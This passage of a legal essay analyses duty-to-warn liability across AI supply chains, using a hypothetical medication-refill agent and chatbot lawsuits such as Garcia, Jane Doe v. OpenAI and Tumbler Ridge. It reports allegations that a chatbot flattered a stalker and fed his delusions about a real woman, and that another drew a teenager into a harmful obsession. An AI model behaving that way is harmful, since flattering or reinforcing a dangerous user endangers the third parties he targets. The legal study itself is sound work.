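The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. A card for the underlying model is less useful to a deployer, because many failures depend on the tools, memory and permissions that turn the model into an agent. Staufer and colleagues also found that the big AI companies' system cards concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, so a card might not mention an error with dose units.

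The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, where 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. That is a bad sign for anyone hoping to use *Webb*, because enterprise platforms sell to businesses that then deploy agents to deal with other people. These platforms generally leave customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Platforms for building agents also tend to make safety guardrails optional and publish little about their built-in protections. A platform that expects its customers to warn people, but doesn't tell those customers what can go wrong, would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable.

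The index cannot show what developers tell customers privately, and a private notice to A would count as a warning under *Webb*. It also leaves out specialised products such as A's refill agent, and some developers may have published more since. But a deployer choosing between agents at the end of 2025 would have found little public evidence of how most of them fail.

Liability might make this worse. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If M never tests how its model handles dose units, it will have no damaging test results that a patient's lawyer could use against it. The "knowable" standard limits this tactic, but less effectively for errors that nobody outside M is likely to discover. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts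 to ensure that developers look for such risks. Some statutes already require documentation.

### Which deployers are experts?

A hospital group that tests each new model on 10,000 old prescriptions might well find the unit error itself. If M knew about those tests, it could argue that the group knew or should have known of the danger. M's argument would be weaker if the buyer were a startup full of machine-learning engineers. They know that language models make mistakes, much as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos is harmful, but they may not know that this model confuses two particular units, especially if M kept its results private.

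Expertise can also go out of date. A deployer might spend a year learning how M's old model fails, and then M might replace it with one that fails in other ways. The deployer's expertise would not cover those new failures.

One objection to using *Webb* here is that most deployers are much smaller than Johns-Manville, which once had 30,000 employees. A two-doctor practice can set up an agent by filling in a template, and probably has nobody who would read a system card. If M could pass its duty on to every such customer, many patients would never get a warning.

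The test already covers much of this, because it depends on who the buyer is. M could not claim that the practice should have known about the unit error, so it would have to give a warning that the two doctors could understand and act on. M would also need some reason to think the doctors would pass the warning on. If they could not, M would have to find another way to protect patients or stop selling the model for that use.

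*Humble* complicates this reply because Hecht looked at the blasting industry as a whole. The trade had known about the dangers of silica dust for decades, so flint suppliers had no duty to warn blasting companies. Yet the general manager who took over Gomez's employer in 1982 testified that he thought of the dust as a nuisance and did not know it caused silicosis. A court that treated AI deployers as one informed group could make the same mistake about the two doctors.

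Even so, the Texas court did not excuse the supplier from warning the workers, who generally didn't know about the danger. It ordered a new trial because the record had no evidence on whether suppliers' warnings could effectively reach them. Much less is also commonly known about AI models than about silica, which doctors linked to lung disease centuries ago. A newly discovered error in a model released last month would not be common knowledge.

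M can avoid most of this argument by sending the warning. The dissenting judges in Special Electric thought adding a line to a contract was a small burden, and emailing every customer with an account is a smaller one. M can reach all 5,000 of them in an afternoon, so it makes little sense for M to rely on what they should know.

### Showing actual reliance

M can warn A by email, but proving that it relied on A to warn others is harder. A standard term making each customer "responsible for its own use of the model" would show that M wanted to shift liability, but it would be weak evidence that M expected A to warn anyone about dose units. A term requiring medical deployers to tell practices and pharmacies about known dosing errors would be much stronger evidence.

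M could also check whether A was doing it, for example by asking for a copy of the notice that A gives to doctors. Under the first Restatement factor, the effort should depend on the danger, so M wouldn't need to check all 5,000 customers. It could concentrate on the 60 or so that handle prescriptions and skip the makers of recipe apps.

A reply from A would be useful evidence, but it could also hurt M. Suppose M asks its medical customers whom they have warned, and A answers that it has told 212 practices and no pharmacies. M now has good evidence that it relied on A to warn the practices. But it can no longer reasonably rely on A to warn the pharmacies, because it knows they have heard nothing.

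Not asking, as a cautious lawyer might therefore advise, would be risky for M under *Webb*, because courts judge the buyer's reliability by what a reasonable supplier would have known. When a mistake can multiply a dose by a thousand, a jury could easily decide that a reasonable supplier would have asked. M would also have to show that it actually relied on its customers to warn, and a plausible account that its lawyers put together after the accident would not be enough. The court accepted that circumstantial evidence about the parties' dealings can prove reliance, so M would not need a signed reply from every customer.

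### Can the provider warn patients directly?

Courts are lenient with bulk suppliers partly because these suppliers have no practical way to reach end users. In *Hoffman*, toluene arrived by tanker truck and went into underground tanks. Toluene is an ingredient of both gasoline and printing ink, and Marshall thought making suppliers warn every end user would be "crushingly" burdensome.

M has more options if it runs the model on its own servers, because A's agent then sends M a request each time it handles a refill. M could attach a note about units to any answer that contains a dose, and change the note on the day it found a new error. The dissenters in *Webb* suggested that information technology might let suppliers of raw materials find and warn the people at risk.

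But M's note would go to A's software, and A decides whether a doctor, pharmacist or patient sees it. M may not know who the patient is or that a pharmacy is involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for companies' limited view beyond their own contract partners. So M can warn A on every refill, but it usually needs A's help to warn the patient. A court should expect M to do more than a toluene supplier to inform the buyer, and perhaps only a little more to inform the public.

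This changes if M offers the model in its own chat app, because M can put the warning on the patient's screen. At the other extreme, a company that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know who its deployers are. It would have to rely on the documentation that comes with the download, much as a bulk supplier relies on a data sheet.

The same test can be applied by analogy to A and the pharmacy, although *Webb* concerned a product and the kidney-test note is a task warning. A might argue that it relied on the pharmacy to check, since any pharmacy should know that this drug can harm people with weak kidneys. The pharmacy probably did know that, but it could not have known that this patient's test was still outstanding, because A's agent had left that out of the handoff. Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos did not make it aware of the risks of crocidolite, so by the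 same reasoning the pharmacy's general knowledge of the drug's risks should not be enough to excuse A.

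## Navy pumps: who must warn when the danger lies in the combination

Special Electric sold asbestos, which was dangerous whatever its buyers did with it. A company can also sell something harmless that becomes dangerous once the buyer adds another company's part. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when the seller must warn about that danger. The ruling is part of maritime law, the federal law on injuries and business at sea, so it doesn't bind courts in ordinary product cases on land.

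John DeVries served in the US Navy from 1957 to 1960, and Kenneth McAfee served for more than 20 years. Both worked on ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended. Five manufacturers made some of this equipment and delivered much of it "bare-metal", meaning without asbestos. The Navy added the asbestos later. Both men developed cancer and died while their lawsuits were under way.

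The sailors' families had few other parties to sue, because the makers of the asbestos parts had gone bankrupt and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune. The families argued that the equipment makers should have warned about asbestos, because sailors who knew of the danger could have worn masks. The equipment makers replied that someone else had added the asbestos.

### Three possible rules

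Lower courts had taken three approaches to this problem.

| Rule | When a manufacturer must warn about a part that someone else adds |
| --- | --- |
| Foreseeability | When it could foresee that people would use its product with the part, even if the product didn't need it |
| Bare-metal defense | Never, if it did not make, sell, distribute or install the part, even if its product needed the part and it knew of the danger |
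| Middle rule | When its product requires the part and it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous |

The trial court had ruled for the manufacturers, and an appeals court had revived the case under the foreseeability rule. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose the middle rule. Under Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, a manufacturer has a duty to warn if three conditions hold:

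1. Its product requires the addition of a part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the product and the part together are likely to be dangerous in their intended use.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

A product also "requires" a part if the product would be useless without it, if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, or if the manufacturer supplies the product with such a part and knows that buyers will have to replace it with a similar one. The justices did not decide whether the five companies met these conditions. They sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider.

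### Overwarning and the choice of rule

Kavanaugh rejected the foreseeability rule because people can use most products with many others. A manufacturer would have to imagine all those uses and warn about them, which would be expensive and would give users too many warnings, a problem lawyers call overwarning. The dissent quoted an earlier appeals court on why overwarning is dangerous: "The inclusion of each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item."

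The manufacturers said the middle rule would cause overwarning too. The Supreme Court answered that the rule applies only when a product needs the part, and that the states already using it had reported no serious problem. Kavanaugh also thought a pump maker would often be better placed to warn than an insulation maker, because the pump maker knows what the finished equipment will be, while the insulation maker may know only that its material could be used in many products. He added that maritime law has always shown special concern for sailors.

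Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have kept what he called the traditional rule, under which each manufacturer warns about its own product. He argued that asbestos makers understand asbestos best, and that making other companies share the duty weakens the asbestos makers' incentive to warn. In his example, someone buying a butcher's knife expects a warning about sharp blades but not about undercooked meat. Gorsuch also thought it unfair to impose a duty on companies that could not have known about it when they sold the equipment decades earlier.

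His most useful objections for software concern the wording of the test. He asked whether a product "requires" a part if a worse or more expensive substitute exists, and whether the duty ends when better substitutes appear. He also asked whether a manufacturer may assume the other company will give its own warning. The majority did not answer these questions in detail.

### The rule on land

Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement on products liability, often called the component parts rule, is closer to Gorsuch's view. It makes a component supplier liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes harm. Otherwise, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

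In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the Supreme Court of California reached a similar result in another Navy asbestos case. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs on the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967. At least 20 years earlier, Crane had supplied valves for the ship and Warren had supplied pumps. Some of this equipment had contained asbestos gaskets and packing, but the Navy had replaced those parts long before O'Neil came aboard. The dust he breathed came from the replacements and from outside insulation, all made by other companies. He developed mesothelioma in 2004 and died just over a year later.

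The court rejected the family's strict liability and negligence claims. A manufacturer is not liable for another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. The Navy had specified asbestos, but there was no evidence that the pumps and valves needed it to function, and Crane had made some valves without it. The judges held that "mere compatibility" with asbestos parts did not make the equipment defective.

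The two cases differ partly in their facts, since the equipment in *DeVries* did need asbestos, but they also differ in law. Crane and Warren had shipped some equipment with asbestos gaskets that would wear out. If the companies knew the Navy would have to replace those gaskets with similar ones, that could have met the first condition in *DeVries*. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so *O'Neil* may matter more to them.

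### Agents that need other agents

No court appears to have applied either ruling to a chain of AI agents, but the *DeVries* conditions can easily be applied to a hypothetical one. Suppose A's refill agent can approve a renewal but needs a pharmacy's agent to fill it. A's agent leaves the "restrictions" field blank if a test is still pending, and A then learns that many pharmacy agents treat a blank field as permission to release the drug.

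A's agent is useless for refills without a pharmacy's agent, so the first condition holds. A knows the combination is dangerous and has no reason to think pharmacies or patients have noticed. By analogy with *DeVries*, A would have to warn them, even though another company wrote the software that misreads the blank field. In California, A could cite *O'Neil* to argue that the danger lies in someone else's product. That argument would be weaker if A had designed the order form or helped pharmacies connect to it, because A would have participated in creating the combination.

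An agent that can connect to others but doesn't need them is different. Company G sells an office assistant that writes and summarises documents without outside tools, but can connect to any of 3,000 of them. A care home connects it to a medication-reminder agent that uses the wrong time zone, and a resident takes a double dose. G could have foreseen that somebody would connect a reminder tool, but that alone would not create a duty to warn under either ruling. The result could change under *DeVries* if G told care homes in its setup guide to install that particular tool.

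Many agents will fall between A's and G's. G's assistant might be able to answer questions about medicines without a drug database, but much less accurately. Gorsuch's question about which parts are required and which are merely preferred then becomes hard to answer. One sensible approach is to look at what the seller promised, because the Supreme Court tied the need for a part to whether the product would work as intended. If G advertises that its assistant can manage a resident's medicines, the assistant needs a drug database to do that job, and G should warn about the known dangers of using one.

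By the same reasoning, A has more responsibility than the model provider, M, to warn about dangerous combinations. M is like a parts maker that sells to thousands of customers, while A knows what its finished agent does. But M could still be liable in some cases. Kavanaugh left open whether a parts maker might also have a duty to warn, and a supplier that helps build the finished product can be liable even under the Restatement. Plaintiffs in a chatbot suit have already brought a component claim against Google, and a new European Union directive also covers component makers.

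### Can software have too many warnings?

The case against overwarning rests on the limits of human attention, but overwarning would be expensive even when the reader is an agent, whose attention doesn't flag. If G had to warn about every pair of its 3,000 tools, it would have to write and check warnings for about 4.5 million combinations, most of which no customer would ever use.

Agents also have to handle the warnings they receive. If A's agent stopped at every general caution about unit errors or unfamiliar pharmacies, it would hold up nearly every refill, and A's staff would probably turn the warnings off. If it passed them all to the clinician who approves 200 refills an hour, the clinician would be even less likely to notice the kidney test.

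G could reduce the problem by storing a warning about a pair of tools and showing it only when a customer connects both, which a printed label can't do. This makes a duty to warn about known dangerous combinations more reasonable for agents than for pumps. Stored warnings don't help with combinations whose danger nobody has discovered.

### When every agent works as specified

Before A noticed the problem, its engineers had told it to send only confirmed restrictions, so it left the field blank while the kidney test was pending. The pharmacy's engineers had told their agent, B, to read a blank field as "no restriction" so that unfinished forms would not delay patients. Both agents followed their instructions exactly, and the patient got the drug too early.

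The asbestos in the *DeVries* equipment was dangerous by itself, but an expert who inspected A's agent and B separately might find nothing wrong with either. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can pass their individual evaluations and still fail together, sometimes only after a problem has built up over time. They recommend testing all the agents together, set up as they will run in practice, over several rounds in a controlled environment.

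Testing every pair of agents may not reveal every dangerous combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examined updates to the software components around a model. For each set of three updates, the researchers tested the original system, each update alone, each pair and all three together. They found cases where all three together were unsafe although every smaller combination was acceptable. These components belonged to one system, and testing would usually be harder if they belonged to different companies. Testing groups of three also requires more tests, since ten agents form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three.

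These failures are difficult for product law because a plaintiff normally points to a defective product. They can also be hard to trace. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where an agent may pick up strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, so any harm it then causes may not be traceable to one person's choices. Even *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools for AI harms, accepts that it may be hard to assign fault for some machine behavior.

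But harm can have clear causes even when no part is defective, as in the refill case. The patient would have been safe if either A had written "pending" in the field or B had stopped at the blank, so both companies' choices meet the usual test of factual causation. The patient's problem is that there is no obvious act of carelessness to point to.

Causation is harder to prove in larger groups. Suppose 1,000 hospital purchasing agents all react to a rumor by ordering the same drug, and a patient elsewhere dies because supplies have run out. Removing any one agent would probably have changed nothing, so each company can say that the death would have happened anyway. Better records of what each agent did would not refute that argument. Yao would use the interaction log to find where events departed from the authorised task, but here every agent may have followed its instructions.

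*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law as a precedent, since a court can hold a company liable as a single entity without having to assign the whole loss to one employee. But a company has money and a legal identity of its own, whereas a temporary chain of agents has neither. Somebody would have to create a shared fund or agree in advance to pay on the group's behalf. Companies that deal with each other every day might arrange this by contract, but that is unlikely when their agents meet for only one job.

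### What the companies could have known

A company cannot warn about a danger it has no means of discovering, but the general danger of agents interacting badly is now well known. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and deployers to test for problems between agents even if each agent has already been evaluated as safe. A court could use such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do, although the guidance wouldn't prove that A should have found this particular mismatch.

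A could also have told pharmacies what a blank field meant without knowing that it was dangerous. One line would have been enough: "Blank means no *confirmed* restriction; a test may be pending." B's engineers could then have seen the conflict with their own rule. *DeVries* would not require this, because A did not yet have reason to know that the combination was dangerous. As a standard of reasonable care, though, it looks better than asking A to predict every accident, because it takes little effort and only A knows for certain what its blank fields mean.

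### Relaxing foreseeability

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes making it easier for injured people to sue developers of autonomous agents. American courts may consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case: whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it acted carelessly, and whether the harm was too remote from its conduct. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury usually decides the other two questions. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, while courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts of each case.

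Abungu worries most about the fact-specific approach. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who accepted this could end the case before a jury heard it. Abungu wants courts to treat personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable in general. The patient's family would then not have to show at the duty stage that anyone could have predicted this particular error.

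His main reason is that developers choose to build opaque, autonomous systems because these perform better, so they should not benefit when the systems become hard to predict. He answers the objection that unpredictability is inherent in the technology by arguing that developers could make different trade-offs. He also rejects the defense that everyone in the industry builds models this way, since courts have often found common practices careless.

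This argument fits the heart patient's case better than the refill patient's. Nothing about the blank field was opaque, and two simple programs with no AI in them could have failed in the same way. The better reason to hold A and the pharmacy to a duty is that they chose to connect two systems without comparing the rules each followed.

A's lawyers might also argue that an agent that works as specified has not malfunctioned. Given his view of the hospital example, Abungu would probably not want the case dismissed on that ground. But he would leave the later stages unchanged, so A could still persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the chain of events was too unexpected. His proposal also excludes purely financial losses.

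One objection is that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that compensation matters too, and that wider duties may encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. In a chain of agents, joint testing and publishing what blank fields mean are also general precautions, and they can prevent accidents that nobody has predicted in detail.

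He also notes that courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made evidence hard to obtain. That could help the refill patient if A or the pharmacy had kept no record of the handoff, because the company without records would have to show that it was not responsible.

### Lessons from component law

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, draws on the law of raw materials and components to decide which AI companies should be liable. It proposes considering several factors, and in the refill case they would work roughly as follows:

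- **Relative expertise.** A knows what its blank field means, and the pharmacy knows how B reads it. M has no special knowledge of either.
- **The most efficient time for a safety measure.** The cheapest fix was to add a "pending" option when the companies connected their systems.
- **The context of deployment.** A mistake could seriously injure a patient, so more testing was justified than for an agent that orders office supplies.
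- **Foreseeable uses and risks.** Both companies knew that their agents would handle prescriptions. M may have known only that A worked in healthcare.
- **Participation in the harmful outcome.** A and the pharmacy each supplied half of the mismatch, while M supplied a model that worked correctly.

These factors point to A and the pharmacy, and especially to whichever company designed the connection. They also let a court ask who should have checked the combination even if both parts are sound, which avoids a weakness of searching for a defective part. The drawback, which Gorsuch raised about tests with several factors, is that a company may not know it had a duty until a court has weighed everything after an accident.

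The factors give a less clear answer when a coordinating agent picks A's agent and B while the job is running, because no person designed that combination. The duty to warn probably fits best with the company that deployed the coordinator, since it decided to let software choose the partners and could refuse any agent whose developer doesn't explain how the agent handles missing information. If the deployer is a two-doctor practice using a ready-made coordinator, the company that built the coordinator is better able to make those checks.

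### The UK statement on AI harms

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses these questions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Pinsent Masons predicts in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that it will influence courts. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within a supply chain, and negligence to cover people who have no contract, such as the patient.

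A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to go unnoticed by the radiologists and to cause harm. The requirement that errors be hard to detect resembles the third condition in *DeVries*. The same reasoning could apply to A, which builds an agent for one medical task.

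Customers can use a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. That would usually protect M from a claim over the blank field. It would protect M less from a claim over the dose-unit error, which M had found in its own tests, if M also knew that customers were using the model for prescriptions. A&O Shearman warns that application developers could become a "squeezed middle", liable to the people they serve but unable to recover the money from the model developer.

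The taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks. This could discourage A from fixing the blank field. A&O Shearman thinks this disincentive is limited, because leaving a known fault in place makes accidents more likely and could itself breach a duty.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously. The exception is for acts of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, had worried that injured people might have no one to claim from if a court treated an AI system's newly learned behavior as breaking the chain of causation. Under the exception, some injured people could still be in that position,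 and A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects difficulty at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further.

English courts have ways to handle unclear causes. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that they may ask whether a company "materially contributed" to the damage, even if its conduct alone was not decisive. This might help a claim against the companies behind the 1,000 purchasing agents, although each company's contribution could still be too small to matter. If a company failed to keep records, a court may also draw inferences in the injured person's favor.

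The refill patient might have an easier claim if an NHS trust had arranged the whole service. A trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, and according to A&O Shearman it could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If courts applied the same approach to a harmful combination of tools, the patient could sue the trust without first working out which company should have checked the blank field.

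## Suits over chatbots: software as a product and warnings to third parties

Several AI companies now face failure-to-warn claims, mostly over chatbots. The best-known ruling is from a federal trial court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create characters and talk to them. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had made its chatbots seem human, let children use them without effective age checks, and failed to warn about dangers it knew of. She also sued Google, which had supplied technology for the app.

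Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage, as Sayidali explains in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, a judge decides only whether the claims are legally sufficient. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app harmed Sewell or that a warning would have saved him. Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including the one for failure to warn. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, which other courts are free to disagree with.

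Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must reduce the risk or make sure others take enough precautions. Garcia pointed to published research on human-like chatbots, some of it by the defendants, and to Google's internal research on the dangers of Character.AI. A patient could use M's test results on dose units in the same way. But Sayidali notes that Florida sets a low threshold for duty, and a court elsewhere might require more.

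### Is an agent a product or a service?

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, which would have defeated the product claims. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Missing age checks, but not the conversations themselves, counted as a possible defect. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads the ruling more narrowly, as leaving open whether the app is a product. Conway's "so far as" somewhat supports that reading.

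The distinction comes from cases about books. Sharkey describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which people became severely ill after using a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. The court rejected their product claims against the publisher because they objected to the guide's ideas, not its paper and binding. Yet courts had allowed product claims over aeronautical charts, which pilots use directly as a tool.

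A handoff between agents is hard to place on either side of this line. If A's order form has no field for a pending test, that is a flaw in the software, much like a missing age check. If the form has a notes field but the model writes a summary that leaves out the kidney test, A could argue that the patient is complaining about words. The patient suffers the same injury either way, so it would be odd for the claim to depend on how A's engineers laid out the form. In practice, the patient's lawyers would probably blame the lack of a check on the summary. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that, for this reason, plaintiffs increasingly write their complaints around guardrails, default settings and escalation procedures.

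Courts in California have disagreed on a similar question, whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a state judge held that they were not but let negligence claims proceed. The same year, a federal judge in California examined the platforms' features one at a time and found several of them enough like physical goods to support product claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2024), part of the state litigation, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected a count of "non-product negligent failure to warn" but let the plaintiffs amend it. Plaintiffs can still win without showing that a platform is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield cite a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms.

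Sharkey would classify software by asking whether it is mass-produced. She compares general chatbots to off-the-shelf goods, whereas an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's work may be closer to a service. By her test M's model is a product, because all 5,000 customers use the same one. This holds even though the model looks like a service, since A's agent reaches it through an interface and A never receives a copy. An agent that A had built for a single hospital group might not be a product.

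Google has argued the opposite in another chatbot suit. It told a California court in May that product liability doesn't suit chatbots because their outputs change, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That argument is reasonable for a single odd answer but weak for the dose-unit error, which recurs across customers and which M could describe in one warning. Unless a legislature settles the question, as some bills would, M and A should probably expect courts to examine the part of the system that failed instead of deciding whether the whole system is a product.

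### Suing the model's supplier directly

Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier, although Google did not run Character.AI. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the chatbot's design, gave Character Technologies access to its cloud, and supplied the hardware. She also alleged that building Google's language model into the app made the characters seem human. Those allegations fit the component parts rule because they describe a supplier that helped build the finished product.

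M does much less for a typical customer. It publishes documentation and charges for use, and A's engineers do the rest. If the refill agent failed because of A's own order form, *Garcia* would do little to support the patient's claim against M. The patient would have a better case if M's engineers had spent six weeks at A's office adapting the model to prescriptions. For the dose-unit error, the patient wouldn't need to prove that M helped adapt the model, since the component itself was defective.

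In a newer case, a customer stands between the supplier and the person harmed. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a laptop issued by their daughter's school, drew the 13-year-old into a life-threatening obsession. Google might reply that warning families was the school's job. If the court applied a test like the one in *Webb*, Google would have to show what it had told the school and why it expected the school to pass that on.

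### A victim who never used the product

Jane Doe, who sued OpenAI in a California state court in April 2026, was not complaining about her own use of ChatGPT. She says that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used it to stalk her. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Moghaddas, 2026), gives this sequence of events:

- **August 28, 2025.** OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company deactivated it. He appealed and lost the same day.
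- **August 29.** OpenAI restored the account and apologised for the mistake. Soon afterwards he sent the company a link to a ChatGPT report that rated Doe's behavior and gave her full name.
- **November 13.** Doe wrote to OpenAI, named the man as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more.
- **December and January.** The man sent Doe and her family threats. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

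These are one side's allegations, and Doe has not seen the chat logs. Her lawyers suggest that the employee who restored the account reviewed chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion", but this looks shaky because their evidence is a screenshot from about September 25, four weeks after the review.

Two of Doe's six claims are for failure to warn, and both mainly concern a product warning that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions about real people. California lets bystanders sue over defective products, so Doe does not have to be a customer. Causation is harder to prove, because a notice on ChatGPT's screen would have reached the stalker, who was unlikely to heed it, and not Doe. Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports that both estates have sued for failure to warn, and Adams's estate may face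 the same problem with causation.

Doe also wants the court to make OpenAI warn the people its records identify as targets. Such a warning is closer to a task warning, because it concerns one user and particular victims at a particular time. But Doe might not have learned much from it. She already knew the man was dangerous, and he had copied her on his emails about the deactivation, so OpenAI could have added only what was in his chats.

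Her claim for negligent entrustment seems stronger. Negligent entrustment means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows is likely to misuse it dangerously, and her claim targets OpenAI's decision to restore the account and leave it open. The same claim could work in a chain. If a pharmacist wrote to M with proof that A's agent was releasing drugs despite pending tests, M could no longer treat A as an ordinary customer.

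Doe quickly got part of what she wanted. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6. This temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI had owed Doe a warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail in the same way, and points out that the man was not a party and couldn't defend his free speech rights. Cutting off a deployer affects more people who have no say. If M suspended A, every practice using the refill agent would lose it the same day.

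### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The leading case on warning a stranger about a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

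The California Supreme Court held that if therapists conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if they should have concluded this by the standards of their profession. Warning the victim is one way to meet this duty, and telling the police may be another. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

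American law does not ordinarily require anyone to control another person's behavior or warn others about it. The court made an exception because therapists have a special relationship with their patients, and it did not matter that the psychologist had never met Tarasoff. Although the campus police also knew about Poddar, the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either of them.

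However, someone who helped create the danger owes ordinary reasonable care even without a special relationship. Doe relies heavily on this rule. She alleges that GPT-4o, the model the man was talking to, told him he was a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports about her. If she can prove that this made him more dangerous, she may not need to invoke *Tarasoff*.

The refill patient doesn't need it against A either, because A's agent created the danger by sending an order without the hold. M's position is less clear. Both the note about the kidney test and the incomplete order passed through M's servers, so M arguably had enough information to notice the mistake. But if its model worked properly, M looks more like the campus police than the psychologist.

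### Should an AI company have the same duty?

OpenAI is now arguing about *Tarasoff* in another group of cases. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees had discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. Survivors who sued in September allege that this was a "conscious decision", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

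OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers may help to show that the chatbot behaved carefully, but they also suggest that OpenAI's systems had plenty of signs that something was wrong.

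The case for a duty rests on what the company knows and can do. Users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and only the company can read the whole conversation. It can also close an account in seconds. When staff have already reviewed a threat against a named person, a phone call takes little effort and could save a life.

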